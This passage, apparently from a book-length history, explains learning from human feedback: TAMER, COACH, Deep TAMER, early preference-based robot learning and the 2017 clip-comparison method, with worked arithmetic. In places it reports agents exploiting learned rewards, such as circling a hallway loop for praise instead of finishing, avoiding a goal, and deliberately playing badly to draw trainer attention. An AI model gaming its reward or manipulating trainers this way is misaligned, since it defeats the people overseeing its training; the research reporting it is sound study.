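| 0.15–0.30 s | Accelerate left | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | Accelerate right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | Accelerate right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Accelerating right gets 0.75 of the credit and accelerating left gets 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model stores just one predicted reward for each action in this part of the valley, and both start at 0. The press counts as a reward of 1. The model's prediction for the whole stretch is:

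0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0

The error is therefore 1. The program changes each stored number by a step size, here 0.2, times the error, times the credit:

right: 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.15

left: 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05

The car will now accelerate to the right in this part of the valley. If the trainer rewards the same actions with another press, the model already predicts 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125, so the error is only 0.875. The numbers rise by slightly less than before, to about 0.28 and 0.09.

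Accelerating left has gained some value that the trainer may not have intended. Later feedback can correct this, because the two actions won't always occur together. But the method can't handle the anticipatory rewards that many of Sophie's trainers gave, because it treats every press as feedback on past actions.

### Tetris in three games

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, and Knox and Stone reported results from each person's third attempt. By the third game of that attempt, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. Another method that also learned as it played cleared about 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. An earlier version of that method reached about 42 lines by the third game but lost that skill by the fifth.

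Other methods eventually scored much higher. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the most successful ones, learned nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Human feedback made early learning much faster but did not produce the best final player. This early advantage was smaller for the car, where a standard reinforcement learning algorithm caught up with the average human-trained agent after about five attempts.

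The Tetris agent's designers also made its task easier. The agent chose only where each piece would land, and its model was a weighted sum of measurements the researchers had picked, such as column heights and the number of holes. Results still varied greatly between trainers. In a later Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues found that by the ninth test, 47 of 79 trainers had agents that cleared more than 100 lines per game, while 23 had agents that cleared one line or none.

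### A reward model that doesn't look ahead

The function that predicts the trainer's rewards is a reward model, so researchers were fitting reward models to live scores eight years before the 2017 experiment fitted one to comparisons of clips. TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The 2017 agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts the rewards they expect later.

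Knox and Stone designed TAMER to ignore future reward because a trainer's score already takes an action's consequences into account. They later found that looking ahead could also do harm, because people give so much praise that an agent may earn more by collecting it than by finishing the task. Suppose a robot's task ends when it reaches the kitchen, and it has found a loop in the hallway that earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Even if the trainer presses the reward key ten times when the robot reaches the kitchen, that adds only 10, and then the rewards stop. In 2014, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. They then had 42 people train an agent to reach a goal in a small maze, using discount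 factors from 0 to 1. The agents succeeded less often at higher discount factors, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward. When the researchers made the goal lead straight back to the start, so that reaching it no longer ended the rewards, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose, except at a discount factor of exactly 1.

They also ran a test like the 2017 method, but with feedback from live scores. They fitted reward models to 19 people's feedback on the car and let an agent practise alone on each for 4,000 attempts. The agents did best at low discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 performed as badly as the test allowed, and at 0.99, 18 did. The trainers had been teaching agents that ignored the future, so they might have scored a forward-looking agent differently. Still, an agent could clearly practise alone on a learned reward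 without comparisons. The agents failed at high discount factors because the scores were too generous for a task that ends. Comparisons alone don't solve that problem, because researchers still have to choose the reward's zero point.

### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues objected to TAMER's assumption that an action in a given situation has one correct score. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), rests on the claim that people judge an action against the agent's current policy. An action's advantage is its return minus the average return from the current policy. Suppose turning right is worth 10 and turning left is worth 0. An agent that turns right half the time averages 5, so turning right has an advantage of 5. Once the agent turns right 90% of the time, it averages 9 and the advantage falls to 1. When it always turns right, the advantage is 0. If trainers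 reward the advantage, their praise will fade as the agent improves, which is one possible reason Cobot's satisfied users went quiet. COACH therefore uses feedback only to make recent actions more or less likely, and doesn't store it as a score.

TAMER can unlearn a behaviour when the trainer starts rewarding it less. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They gave it many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for doing so, and it drove forward. The reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the prediction for staying still fell below the prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

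The researchers built this scenario to expose the fault, and one of them was the trainer. Their experiment with the virtual dog also fits the general idea of a changing standard better than it fits the advantage formula. Taking the usual route has an advantage of 0, but people mostly punished the passable dog for doing so again. They were probably also comparing its route with the best one, which the researchers had shown them. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can fail to learn the best behaviour even if trainers do reward the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

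### Keeping trainers engaged

Most of the people who trained the Tetris agent in 2009 had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They said they didn't think they could make it play any better. That was a sensible reason to stop, but it doesn't show whether more feedback would have produced a better agent.

In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox and colleagues first tested whether people respond differently when they know they are teaching. They told 27 people that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. The data were more than four times as likely if the role made no difference as under the researchers' alternative hypothesis. So it seems to matter little whether people believe the behaviour is live or recorded. Both groups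 had to respond at the same pace, so the experiment can't show whether being able to pause or replay a recording would improve people's judgement.

The second experiment tested whether an agent could regain a trainer's attention by playing badly. For 19 trainers, the agent always chose the move it rated highest. For another 30, it became more likely to choose a poor move whenever feedback became less frequent. For a third group of 30, the agent made poor moves on a schedule copied from someone else's session, so the moves didn't depend on how often that trainer gave feedback.

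Across all trainers, agents that played badly did not get feedback significantly more or less often, and they learned to play worse. Among the more successful trainers, those whose agents reacted to silence gave more feedback than those whose agents always played their best. But the two groups had only 10 and 16 people, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The extra feedback may also have been less useful, because much of it was about moves that a good player wouldn't consider.

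In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues tried giving trainers more information instead. They let 51 people train a Tetris agent over the internet for up to a week. Some saw a bar graph of the agent's scores in past games, some saw a graph of how uncertain it was about each move, and the rest saw neither. The uncertainty bar rose when the agent faced a position unlike those it had already received feedback on.

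| Graph shown | Trainers | Extra feedback, compared with no graph | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Past scores | 16 | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both graphs increased feedback, but the group that gave the most feedback had the worst agents. Li and colleagues suspected that these trainers were trying to shrink the uncertainty bar rather than improve the play, since any feedback, good or bad, would shrink it. But the differences in final score could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that displays affect attention than that they affect learning.

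A much larger study reached a similar result. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, recruited 561 visitors, 352 of them children, at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors took part in groups of up to four, usually relatives or friends, and each spent 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. Some groups saw a leaderboard ranking everyone's agent. The researchers told some people that the program would learn from their facial expressions too, though it used only key presses. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* analysed 498 sessions, after excluding people who, for example, had misunderstood the instructions.

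People who saw the leaderboard gave more feedback than those who didn't, but the effect was small and only borderline significant. Their agents also scored somewhat higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so many participants, a large benefit from competition would probably have shown up.

These studies suggest that designers can more easily get trainers to press keys more often than to train better. The training was also much shorter than deep reinforcement learning needs. The longest training in the week-long Tetris study lasted about 20,000 steps, while the Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million.

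### Deep TAMER learns to bowl

The original TAMER needs someone to choose the measurements that go into its model. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) replaces the weighted sum of those measurements with a neural network that predicts the trainer's reward from the game screen.

The network takes in the two most recent screens, which contain 51,200 pixel values. About 1,000 key presses provide very little feedback for learning from so many inputs, so Deep TAMER splits the network in two. The front part compresses the screens to 100 numbers. Deep TAMER trains it beforehand as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images by reconstructing them, using screens from a program that presses buttons at random. This stage needs no human feedback. Only the back part learns during the live session. It has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions,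 so it contains only about 2,000 adjustable numbers.

The researchers also got more out of each key press by storing it with the steps it might refer to. They assumed that a press referred to something 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. At 20 steps a second, that range covers 76 steps, and the program treated the press as a score for each one. Trainers gave feedback about every 25 steps, but the program trained on a sample of stored feedback every 10 steps.

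Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. Another nine trained the original TAMER in the same way.

| Learner | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | 15 minutes of live feedback | Beat its trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15 |
| Original TAMER, given the same screens | 15 minutes of live feedback | Learned no useful policy |
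| Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning methods | 15 minutes, using the game's own score | Learned no useful policy |

Six of the nine people each trained an agent that played better than they did. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for Bowling, which learned from human demonstrations. Deep reinforcement learning had done poorly at the game even with much longer training. Warnell and colleagues cite scores of 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training.

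The comparison with the original TAMER is the most informative because people gave live scores in both cases. The original failed with raw images because of its model and the way it learned. Once Deep TAMER improved both, live scores were enough to train a deep network.

### How far one game generalises

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER only on Bowling, because collecting a lot of human feedback is hard. The game happens to avoid most of the difficulties of live scoring.

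A player in Bowling decides where to stand, when to release the ball and whether to make it spin, and then can only watch. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the decisions that mattered. Deep TAMER also tested a narrower range of delays, which gave most of the credit to the last second before the feedback, and the agents learned less well. The wider range, which reaches back four seconds, works in Bowling because it usually contains only one throw. In a game where a player makes several important moves in that time, it would give them all the same score.

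The fallen pins also gave trainers a clear, unchanging standard, so the experiment hardly tested whether their scores would drift. Each throw has little effect on the next, so an agent loses little by ignoring the future. Because every throw takes place on the same lane, random play produces most of the screens that the front part of the network needs to recognise, whereas in a game with many levels it might never get past the first.

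Some of these features would make Bowling awkward for the 2017 comparison method. A clip of one or two seconds could easily end before the ball reached the pins, leaving the person to guess which throw was better. A fair test of the two kinds of feedback would need several games, some faster than Bowling, and would use the same people for both methods, or at least the same amount of human time.

Researchers also tested live scoring outside Bowling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combined COACH with deep networks and compared the resulting method with Deep TAMER in the 3D game Minecraft, again using raw pixels.

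Warnell and colleagues pointed out that Deep TAMER ran on an ordinary laptop and, unlike the comparison method, didn't need a simulator running in the background while the person gave feedback. That makes it attractive for a physical robot, which can't practise millions of times overnight. But a Deep TAMER agent doesn't use its reward model to practise alone, so it stops improving when its trainer stops giving feedback.

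## Comparing robot behaviours before deep learning, 2011 to 2014

Two groups introduced comparisons to reinforcement learning in 2011. One was concerned with outcomes that are hard to express as numbers, and the other wanted to train swarms of robots that nobody knew how to program or steer. Neither reason had much to do with tired or inconsistent live trainers. The second group's methods, and another team's method from 2012, learned simple tasks from roughly 5 to 50 comparisons, though a program usually made the comparisons in place of a person. In 2014, another group taught a real robot hand from numerical ratings of finished movements, so comparison wasn't the only alternative to live scoring.

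### Outcomes that people can rank but not price

In football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say how many corners a goal is worth. Standard reinforcement learning needs that number because it adds rewards together.

The first group's main example was chemotherapy, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the patient sicker. In 2009, other researchers had built a simulation of this treatment for reinforcement learning. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. They noticed that these numbers strongly affected the results, yet nothing about cancer makes −60 a better choice than −30 or −600.

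The 2011 group replaced the numbers with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. If the patient survives only one, that one is better. If the patient survives both, one is better if its final tumour size and worst sickness are both no worse than the other's. Otherwise the rule doesn't rank them. A program applied this rule to simulated patients and learned to rank four possible doses for a patient's current condition. On 200 new simulated patients, its treatments led to fewer deaths than giving any fixed dose or choosing doses at random.

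The rule avoids deciding how much sickness a smaller tumour is worth by leaving some comparisons open. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and the other causes less sickness, neither counts as better, and there may be no single best policy. A doctor who chose between them would reveal something about that trade-off. A method that fits one score to many such choices, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, therefore also ends up with a trade-off, but nobody has to state it in advance.

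### Show, compare, fit, choose

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a different problem. An engineer can see whether a swarm of small robots is doing its job without knowing what each robot should do to bring that about. This rules out both writing a reward function for a single robot and demonstrating the right behaviour. Simulators were unreliable as well, because cheap robots differ from one another. The researchers therefore asked the expert only to recognise the better of two behaviours. Their method repeats four steps:

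1. The robot shows the expert a complete behaviour.
2. The expert ranks it against earlier ones. In the 2012 version, the expert only says whether it beats the best so far.
3. A program fits a utility function, which gives every behaviour a score, to the expert's answers.
4. The robot tries out variations of its policy alone, scores them with the utility function and picks one to show next.

The third step requires a way to describe behaviour. The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 adjustable numbers, and a tiny change in them could make the robot turn left at a wall instead of right. Fitting the utility function directly to these numbers didn't speed up learning. Using the robot's log of sensor and motor readings worked better. A program grouped similar readings into situations and described each behaviour by the share of time the robot spent in each situation.

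Suppose there are three situations, and the expert has seen behaviours A and B and prefers B:

| Behaviour | Pushing against a wall | Following a wall | Crossing open floor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.58 |

The program looks for the smallest weights that put B a full point ahead of A. They are −1.67 for pushing against a wall and 0.83 for each of the other two situations, so the utility of A is:

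0.6 × (−1.67) + 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.83 = −0.67

The expert has never seen C, but the same weights rank it above B, so it is a good candidate to show next. As the expert gives more answers, the program looks for weights that fit them all, allowing some violations if the answers conflict.

A situation the robot has never encountered has a weight of 0, so the utility function doesn't reward finding new ones. The 2011 method therefore added a bonus for behaviours unlike those the expert had already seen.

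The researchers ran their tests in a simulator, although they wanted to do without simulators, and a program answered in place of the expert. In one task, a robot had to cross a maze using infrared sensors with a range of 6 centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked the same. With a utility function to filter out unpromising behaviours, it reached the far end after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 without one. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the utility function made learning about ten times faster. On a small grid, however, a program that ignored the expert and only looked for new behaviours found the best route in about 20 demonstrations, while the researchers' method took about 30.

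### Choosing what to show next

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the novelty bonus with an estimate of how useful the expert's next answer would be. After a few comparisons, many different sets of weights still agree with everything the expert has said. For each set, the program takes the utility of the new behaviour or of the best one so far, whichever is higher, and then averages over the sets:

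value of showing a behaviour = average of max(its utility, utility of the best so far)

Suppose the best behaviour so far has a utility of 5 under every set of weights. A cautious variation has 5.5 under every set, while a bold one has 9 under half of them and 1 under the other half, which averages 5. The robot shows the expert the bold one, because it can keep the old behaviour if the expert dislikes the new one. The value of showing the bold variation is therefore (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, compared with 5.5 for the cautious one. The program approximates this average because computing it exactly would take too long.

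The researchers tested the method on two simulated problems, the car in the valley and chemotherapy. In both, it needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with much more information because it infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration.

A program again supplied the answers. In the chemotherapy task, it preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, giving the two equal weight. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it only tests how quickly the method learns a known trade-off. It doesn't test whether comparisons help when nobody can specify the trade-off.

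### People who make mistakes

In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried the approach on a real robot and judged its behaviour themselves. *Interactive Robot Education* describes how they taught an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. After watching each run of 80 steps, the expert triggered the e-puck's front sensors to mean "better than the best so far" or its back sensors to mean "worse", and returned it to the start.

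In all five trials, the robot reached its goal after five comparisons. In one of them, the expert mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal. This misled the robot, but it recovered one comparison later. The task was very small, though. The researchers had defined 16 situations and 5 actions by hand and given the robot a table of how each action leads from one situation to another.

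*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) allows for an expert who makes mistakes, and assumes that mistakes are most likely when two behaviours are almost equally good. In a simulated grid world, a program that assumed an unreliable expert learned less from each answer, so it went on showing poor behaviours. These were hard to tell apart, so the simulated expert made more mistakes than it did with a program that assumed a reliable expert. Comparisons may therefore be least dependable early in training, when everything the agent does is bad.

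### Short clips and a hidden target policy

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) objected that the 2011 method required an expert to watch long behaviours, because short ones give a poor estimate of how a robot divides its time. They instead asked the expert which of two short clips, both starting from the same state, was closer to the desired behaviour. Most clips were 10 or 20 steps long. Clips of a simulated bicycle lasted 300 steps, but the steps were so brief that each clip covered only a few seconds of riding.

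Their program doesn't fit a reward function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and keeps track of how probable each candidate is. To test a candidate, it simulates what that policy would do from the same starting state and measures how far each clip is from the result. The probability that the expert prefers the first clip is then:

Φ((distance of second clip − distance of first clip) / σ)

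Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. Suppose σ is 1 and two candidates, P and Q, are equally probable. Under P, the distances are 2 for the first clip and 3 for the second, so the expert would prefer the first with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. Under Q, the distances are swapped, so the probability is 0.16. If the expert chooses the first clip, the probability that P is the target rises from 0.5 to 0.84.

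The program can also choose which pairs of clips to show the expert. The more selective of its two methods generates many pairs, estimates how much the expert's answer to each would change these probabilities, and picks the pair with the largest expected change. For the car in the valley, 50 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often showed nearly identical behaviour. Choosing the pairs made little difference for the bicycle or a simulated acrobat.

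A program that knew the target policy generated all the answers using the formula above, including its random errors. The learner's assumptions about the expert were therefore correct by design. Real people might judge clips by something other than distance from an ideal run, and Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether the method could work with them.

### Rating a robot's grasp

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) accepted that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but thought that comparisons wasted information, because a choice between two behaviours conveys at most one bit. They cited psychological research suggesting that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging a simple stimulus, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. A rating can also show that one behaviour is much better than another. People may convey less about a robot's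 movements than about a simple stimulus, so the researchers designed their method to tolerate noisy ratings.

The reward model, a Gaussian process, predicts a rating for each movement and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It separately estimates how much the expert's ratings vary by chance. The robot practises using the predicted ratings and requests a new one only when the uncertainty about a promising movement is large compared with this chance variation. It then repeats the movement for the expert to rate.

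The researchers used this to teach a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small box filled with metal bars. An expert rated whole grasps on a scale from −1000 to 1000. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials and learned a successful grasp with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed the most ratings because a thumb joint failed and the robot had to find another way to hold the box. The researchers then used the reward model from the first trial to teach the robot to grasp a pestle without any new ratings. When they instead used a simple reward function they had written themselves, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright.

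This system still used scores, but it differed from live scoring in the same three other ways as the 2017 method. The expert judged after the movement, rated a whole grasp rather than a single action, and trained a reward model that the robot could practise on alone. Positive bias would do little harm here, because each attempt earns one predicted rating and the robot can't collect extra praise by repeating a loop. Drift in the expert's standard would still be a problem, because the model treats noise in the ratings as random variation around a fixed standard.

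The researchers didn't test comparisons on the same task, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback was more efficient. They still used ratings in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (2015), which added an experiment where a real robot swung up a pendulum.

### Why the tasks stayed small

| Work | Task | What the expert judged | Judgements | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
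| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Simulated maze | Complete run against earlier runs | 39 on average | Program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Simulated car and chemotherapy | Complete run against the best so far | About 15 | Program |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Simulated car | Pair of short clips | About 50 | Program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2013 | Real wheeled robot | Complete run against the best so far | 5 | The researchers |
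| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Real robot hand | Rating of one grasp | 6, 12 and 27 | Person |

These numbers are far smaller than the hundreds or thousands of comparisons that trained each agent in 2017, but the earlier tasks were much easier. Christiano and colleagues say that Akrour's group worked only with small sets of states or with continuous tasks that had four degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently), while the simulated robots in the 2017 work had dozens.

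They also describe the features in that work as hand-coded. This is true of the e-puck's 16 situations, and the other two groups chose their own measurements, such as the car's speed or the forces on the robot's fingertips. Automatic grouping produced the maze robot's situations, but their number grows exponentially as the groups become finer, which would make the method hard to apply to something as varied as a video-game screen. Shares of time also leave out the order of events, so a robot that turns left and then right can look the same as one that turns right and then left.

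Judging complete runs was slow too. In the maze, a run lasted 2,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

Akrour's group suspected in 2011 that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run, and by 2013 they planned to use shorter excerpts. But it was hard to decide where an excerpt should begin. Wilson and colleagues' simulated bicycle spiralled out of control from most starting positions, whatever the rider did, so a pair of clips would have shown two similar falls. Wilson's group therefore started every clip with the bicycle nearly upright, which they could do only because they had a simulator and knew which positions would give useful comparisons.

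## The 2017 experiment that trained deep networks on compared clips

Wilson's group could restart their simulated bicycle from any position, so both clips in a pair began from the same one. Christiano and colleagues cut clips from whatever the agent was doing, so the clips in a pair could begin from different positions. They asked people which clip was better and used the answers to train deep networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. With 700 answers per task, their robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's own reward function. With 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, a robot learned to do backflips.

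The experiment showed that a few hours of human judgement can train a deep network if the judgements are used to train a reward model. It is weaker evidence that people should compare clips rather than score them. The researchers found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but published no measurement of this. When they tested scores in place of comparisons, a program rather than people supplied the scores, without error.

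### Three processes running side by side

The system did three things at once:

1. **Practice.** The agent acted in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. **Comparison.** A program cut pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to a person.
3. **Fitting.** The program adjusted the reward model to agree with the answers collected so far.

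The agent kept practising on the latest reward model while a contractor was busy or away, and new comparisons changed the reward when they arrived. The researchers chose learning algorithms that adjust the policy directly because these had worked well with changing rewards in earlier work.

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, in the Atari games. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded any pair marked "can't tell". Contractors who judged an Atari game first played it for five minutes, since a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about.

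The researchers tried to make people's comparisons of clips the agent's only information about its goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the networks couldn't use it. They asked for more comparisons early in training. An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from an agent acting at random, and the rate then fell to about a tenth of its starting level after 45 million steps. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that judgements of new behaviour carried enough weight.

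The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers. The program rescaled their predictions and averaged them. For each query, it drew about ten candidate pairs of clips and picked the one on which the networks disagreed most. A person's answer would help resolve estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the chance that they would prefer the first clip, but it would probably add little if all three estimates were 0.9.

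This selection may not have helped much. In some tasks, the agents learned better when the researchers picked pairs at random. A follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also found no benefit and dropped the ensemble because it slowed training. Queries chosen by uncertainty later beat random ones in *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tasks for learning from preferences, but gave only a modest gain in *LEMUR* (2026).

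### From an answer to a reward

The Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns the two clips' total predicted rewards, R₁ and R₂, into a probability:

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the probability is:

7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

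In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the same formula is still the standard basis for reward models in language-model training.

Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the actual answers as probable as possible. The program does this by minimising a loss, which it adds up over all pairs:

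loss = −[μ₁ × log P(first preferred) + μ₂ × log P(second preferred)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer as 1 and 0 for the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip, 0.81 for a tie and 1.31 for the second clip, so the least expected answer changes the model most.

People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the right answer is. If the totals are 10 apart, the formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so one slip would have a loss of 10 and could distort the model. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer picks each clip half the time, so the probability in the example becomes:

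0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71

With this allowance, the probability of choosing either clip never falls below 0.05, and a single choice never has a loss above 3.

A contractor's choice between two clips doesn't show which part of the preferred clip they liked. Suppose they prefer a clip in which a spaceship drifts left and then shoots an enemy. Training raises the predicted reward for drifting as much as for shooting. In another pair, a ship that drifts left and hits nothing may lose to one that shoots an enemy, which lowers the predicted reward for drifting. Over many comparisons, shooting ends up with the higher predicted reward. Unlike TAMER, the program doesn't have to allow for a trainer's reaction time, but it needs enough varied comparisons to work out which actions deserve credit.

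### The missing zero point

If the model predicted an extra 0.2 for each of the 25 steps in an Atari clip, both totals would rise by 5, to 7 and 6. The probability would still be 0.73, because adding 5 multiplies every term in the formula by e⁵, which cancels out. So however many pairs of equally long clips people compare, their answers can't show whether an ordinary step deserves a small reward or a small penalty.

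The comparisons also have to link the things being judged because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, a fitted model supports meaningful comparisons only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If people compared only clips from the same level of a game, their answers wouldn't show which level was better to be in.

The answers do affect the scale of the rewards, since doubling the totals to 4 and 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. That scale reflects how reliably people choose the better clip. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's best policy, but deep reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

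An average of zero is an arbitrary choice, and it can do harm if the agent's behaviour affects how long an attempt lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world where every step towards a goal costs 1. Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps and a detour takes 20, and someone adds 2 to the reward for every step:

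| | Original total | After adding 2 per step | After adding 2 per step, all attempts lasting 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, 4 steps | −4 | 4 | 36 |
| Detour, 20 steps | −20 | 20 | 20 |

If the attempt ends at the goal, the added reward makes the detour better than the direct route, and an agent would do best never to arrive. If every attempt lasts 20 steps, with the agent waiting at the goal after arriving, both routes gain 40 and the direct one stays ahead. The first problem is similar to the one generous trainers caused for TAMER agents that looked ahead. Comparisons remove the trainer's generosity from the data, but the researchers' choice of zero point can have the same effect.

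Christiano's group removed variable-length attempts altogether. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the attempt but brought a penalty in the task's own reward function, and the agent had to learn from the feedback to avoid falling. In the Atari games, the group hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game. They explained that an ending reveals something about the task, and they wanted human feedback to be the only guidance. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing zero point also helps explain why fixed lengths became common practice. In their grid worlds, the standard formula performed "catastrophically poorly" without a correction.

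Another remedy is to continue each recording after the attempt ends, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. Some clips then include these steps, which gives the model a fixed point to measure from. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) and found that it reduced but didn't eliminate the bias for or against ending an attempt.

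Continuous games also have a drawback. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before it runs out of air. Ibarz's agents, which trained in the same continuous setting, never learned to surface, because the extra time they could spend shooting outweighed the small penalty for ending a game.

### What people judge in a clip

The formula assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. Only the second clip shows damage, so it has the lower total reward, yet most people would probably prefer it.

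The researchers hypothesised that people instead judge each clip by how far it departs from the best possible decisions. They tested this by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare clips from a simple delivery game. A formula based on this hypothesis predicted the workers' answers better than the total-reward formula and led to better policies. But it assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

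If they are right, people who compare recordings look ahead, as Knox and Stone assumed live trainers do. The 2023 paper tries to explain why the 2017 method works anyway. A model fitted to these comparisons learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available. Using that estimate as a reward can still lead to the right policy, and it can speed up learning because the agent finds out at once whether an action was good.

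Instructions may also bring people's answers closer to what the formula assumes. A contractor in the 2017 experiment who strictly followed the rule to judge only what happened in the clip would have preferred the clip in which the car hadn't crashed yet.

### How much watching the method saved

At the contractors' average pace of three to five seconds per query, a robot task took:

700 × 3 to 5 seconds = 35 to 58 minutes

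An Atari game took longer:

5,500 × 3 to 5 seconds = 4.6 to 7.6 hours

The researchers said the longest experiments took five hours, so the Atari contractors must have averaged little more than three seconds per comparison. Ibarz's group allowed for a slower rate of 750 answers an hour, or nearly five seconds each.

Watching all 50 million steps of an Atari run would have taken about 926 hours, 120 to 200 times as long as judging the clips took. The contractors saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, which is 0.55% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues put the share that people judged at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website, but at less than 1% in the paper itself, which fits this calculation better.

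The researchers also estimated that about 5,000 answers would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day's use of the computer that trained an Atari agent cost about $25. They therefore concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. Paying someone the same wage to watch the whole run would have cost about $6,700.

Nearly all of this saving came from the reward model. People could have scored 5,500 clips one at a time, with only half as much footage to watch. To show that comparisons saved time, the researchers would have had to find that training required more scores than comparisons, or that people took longer to give each score.

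### Robots, games and backflips

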